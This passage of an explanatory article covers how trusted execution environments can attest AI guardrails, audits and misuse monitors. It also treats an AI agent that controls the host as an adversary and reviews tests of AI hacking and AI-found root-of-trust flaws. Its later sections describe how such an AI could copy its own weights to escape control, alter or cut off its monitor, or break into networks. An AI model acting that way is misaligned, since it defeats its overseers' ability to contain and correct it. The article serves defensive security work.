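3. When the agent answers a question x with a response r, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and the value d = H(x, r), where H is a hash function.
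4. The user compares the measurement with one she can compute from the open-source wrapper, then recomputes d from the question and the answer she received.

If both values match, the answer came from a TEE running that guardrail. The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and the check detected every change.

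Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25–38% slower. For example, a guardrail that checks facts by searching the web took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Creating the attestation report added about a tenth of a second. The enclave needed a larger server, which costs $0.192 an hour. This is about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary server that would be suitable, but still under $5 a day.

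Jin and colleagues write that their system should not be advertised as proof of safety, mainly because guardrails make mistakes. In their test, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source guardrail for weaknesses. If the wrapper has a bug, the unmeasured agent might get around it. The researchers suggest letting the developer load only prompts, not executable code.

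Their prototype also left much of the system outside the TEE. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, and so did Llama Guard itself. For those parts, the attestation report shows that the wrapper called a particular service but not how the service produced its answer. The user also has to trust Amazon's hypervisor.

The approach is strongest when the guardrail is a simple rule in ordinary code. A user who knows that every payment passed a check for a $90 limit can be sure that none exceeded $90, because anyone can read the rule. If the guardrail is a model, she knows only that it checked the agent, and both are unpredictable.

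### Attestable audits

A developer could instead prove how a model performed in a test. Schnabl and colleagues proposed attestable audits in 2025. According to Jin and colleagues, these audits assure a user that the model she is talking to has passed a security audit.

The basic method is the same as in Proof-of-Guardrail. A public test program runs in a TEE, takes the model as a secret input and produces a score. The TEE signs the score together with the program's measurement. To connect the score to her own agent, the user also needs a hash of the tested weights, which her client can compare with the hash from the TEE that serves her. The developer then can't invent a score or test one model and deploy another, and the weights stay private.

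A genuine score can still tell the user little about rare failures. Suppose a model pays the wrong account once in 10,000 bills, and the audit gives it 1,000 bills. The probability that it makes no mistake in the audit is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so it would probably pass with a perfect score. The model may also behave differently with the user's tools and instructions than it did in the test. Changing the weights changes the hash, so an updated model needs a new audit. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage of their own system, which lets a developer adopt a tested guardrail without repeating a full audit.

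### An operator that cannot see and must still detect misuse

Customers can misuse an agent platform, for instance to send fraudulent mail. Operators usually look for misuse by scanning prompts and answers, but a TEE that hides customers' data from the operator also hides a fraudster's messages. Gloria Z, in an article written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes running the monitor inside the TEE. She disagrees with people who conclude that private AI services are too dangerous to allow.

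In her proposal, every request must pass through safety classifiers in the same attested program as the model. Flagged material goes to another private AI system, which decides how to respond. The program also writes a summary of each run, without the private text, to a tamper-evident log. An age limit could rely on a cryptographic proof from an identity company, which would show the operator that a customer is old enough without revealing the customer's identity. Anyone who can read the code and check the attestation reports could then confirm that the monitoring happens and that it reveals nothing else.

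The monitor would have to be unusually accurate. Jin and colleagues' results for Llama Guard imply that it wrongly flagged 11% of safe messages. On a platform with 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, a filter with the same error rates would flag 54 unsafe messages and about 1,090 harmless ones, so about 95% of the flagged messages would be harmless. Employees who reviewed them would read many innocent people's messages, which is a good reason to keep the second stage private too.

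But then the operator may have to suspend a customer based on a program's decision without seeing the evidence. A customer who appeals would probably have to reveal her messages to prove her innocence. Publishing the monitor's code helps users check it, but also helps people evade it. The proposal reduces the conflict between privacy and monitoring but does not remove it.

Gloria Z also wants governments to use such reports to verify agreements on AI, which is much harder. An attestation report covers one virtual machine and doesn't show what else the hardware is running. That is enough for the mail agent's user, who only needs to check the machine that holds her data, but not for an inspector who wants to know that a data centre runs only monitored AI.

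Even a small gap in the accounting could be important. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If inspectors can't account for 1% of that capacity, the time it would need to reach 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, is

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or a little under four months. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence, such as power and network measurements, or repeats of randomly chosen computations. Performance counters in the chips could help, but they can also leak private data.

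A government that breaks an agreement may also hold the hardware and influence its manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is hardware that outsiders can't audit. For now, attestation seems better suited to helping a customer check a company than to helping rival states check each other.

### An AI system in the role of the host

Companies may give AI agents administrator rights to maintain servers, and an agent might obtain further rights that nobody intended. The standard threat model for confidential computing already covers an attacker in this position. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, network and storage, and they don't specify that the attacker is a person.

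The isolation in premise 1 and attestation must both hold against an AI system that controls the hypervisor. Such a system could exploit an unfixed hardware flaw as effectively as a dishonest administrator could.

Physical access is harder for an AI system to get than for an operator, because the system can't attach an interposer to a memory module without help from people or robots. If an honest operator is trying to contain the system, the data centre's guards are also on the user's side, whereas a distrusted operator's guards work for the party she distrusts. Premise 5 is therefore easier to defend here, but it still matters because people might help the system, knowingly or not.

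If an AI system writes the enclave program and also decides which measurements clients accept, it is in the same position as a company that runs its own code. Attestation then proves only that the TEE is running the code the AI chose. To keep the AI out of the trust base, someone else has to review the code and control the list of accepted measurements.

The table shows what a TEE could protect from an AI system that controls the host.

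| Asset | What a TEE could prevent | What has to be true | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Copying them in readable form | No unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, and the host can't change who gets the key | Keep the encrypted file in case someone later breaks the encryption |
| Signing keys | Copying the keys | The program that holds them checks every request | Request signatures through an account that has permission |
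| Logs | Changing old entries unnoticed | A copy or counter exists outside the host's control | Stop new entries, which leaves a gap |

All three also depend on the hardware working as designed.

The weights are the most discussed of these assets, because whoever steals them can run the model anywhere, without the owner's safeguards. An AI system might also copy its own weights to escape control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to an attested loader. The loader must not be able to send the weights out.

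A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run a key service on a separate machine, or inside the TEE, which the key never leaves. The owner can also keep the service offline except when loading a model. An AI system with broad administrator rights could defeat the cloud provider's service far more easily than these alternatives.

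Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five security levels for model weights and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant for dangerous models. At those levels, the TEE has to resist physical attacks, keep the encryption key inside and run only audited code. Current servers don't meet the first condition, since their makers don't promise protection against interposers. They may still be secure enough against an AI system without human accomplices, but not against a state that could send people to the building.

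A TEE could also protect a program that monitors the AI system. On an ordinary server, a system that controls the host could alter its own monitor. If the monitor ran in a TEE, the system could only stop it or cut off its inputs. An operator can discourage even that by putting the monitor and the model's loader in the same measured program, so that stopping one stops the other. This works only if there is no other usable copy of the weights.

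### How capable such an adversary may be

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it without human help in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

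This was rapid progress. It was only in April that the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching for intruders, as one would at a real cloud company. The institute also told the models to break in, so the results don't show whether they would try to do so unprompted.

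The tests matter here because confidential computing is designed to protect against an attacker who already controls the host. An AI system that can take over a well-secured company network might gain that control, so it is reasonable for an operator to plan for that possibility. Breaking the TEE itself would be a separate, additional step.

Other tests come somewhat closer to that task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the highest category, "Elite". OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that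 the model had reached this level. TEE firmware is a well-defended system, so an operator shouldn't assume that only human specialists can find the next flaw.

### AI-assisted discovery of TEE flaws

AI already helps people look for such flaws. In the 2025 review of Intel TDX, Google used its Gemini model for analysis and its NotebookLM tool to search the long specifications. The reviewers also read the code themselves, so the review doesn't show AI finding flaws alone. According to Intel, the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

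*MJOLNIR*, a November 2026 study by MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, gives AI agents a much larger part. It searched for flaws in roots of trust. These are small chips, or parts of chips, that check a machine's firmware as it starts and hold the keys for attestation. A flaw in one could let an attacker extract those keys or forge attestation evidence. The study examined three open-source projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Caliptra is designed for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan is already used in Chromebooks.

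Generic bug-finding tools work poorly on this code because many of its flaws don't cause a crash. For example, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had permission to give them. The code also contains deliberate repetition, which guards against physical tampering but can look like a mistake. MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents a short description of each project's threat model. One group of agents examines the source files, a separate agent tries to refute their findings, and another tests the remaining findings on the project's own simulators.

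The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. Some consist of a missing safeguard that would matter only in combination with another attack, and a bug could be counted without a demonstrated attack on a real device. None of the flaws are in TDX or SEV-SNP, but the targets do the same job as the parts of a server that make attestation trustworthy, so the result is strong evidence that AI can find flaws in this kind of code.

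The system still misses many bugs. Of 34 known bugs that developers fixed after the models' training data ended, it found 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With the smaller model, the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 known bugs the searching agents had found. Different runs also found different bugs, so one clean scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

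MacDonald and colleagues have used the same system for defence. In four months, it checked more than 800 proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects. Developers have an advantage if they search for flaws before a chip goes into production. This is especially valuable for flaws in permanent start-up code or the circuits themselves, because no update can repair them.

Attackers have an advantage against servers already in use, because fixes can take many months to reach them. If AI makes flaws quicker to find but chip makers take just as long to fix them, more people will know about each flaw while the mail agent's server is still exposed.
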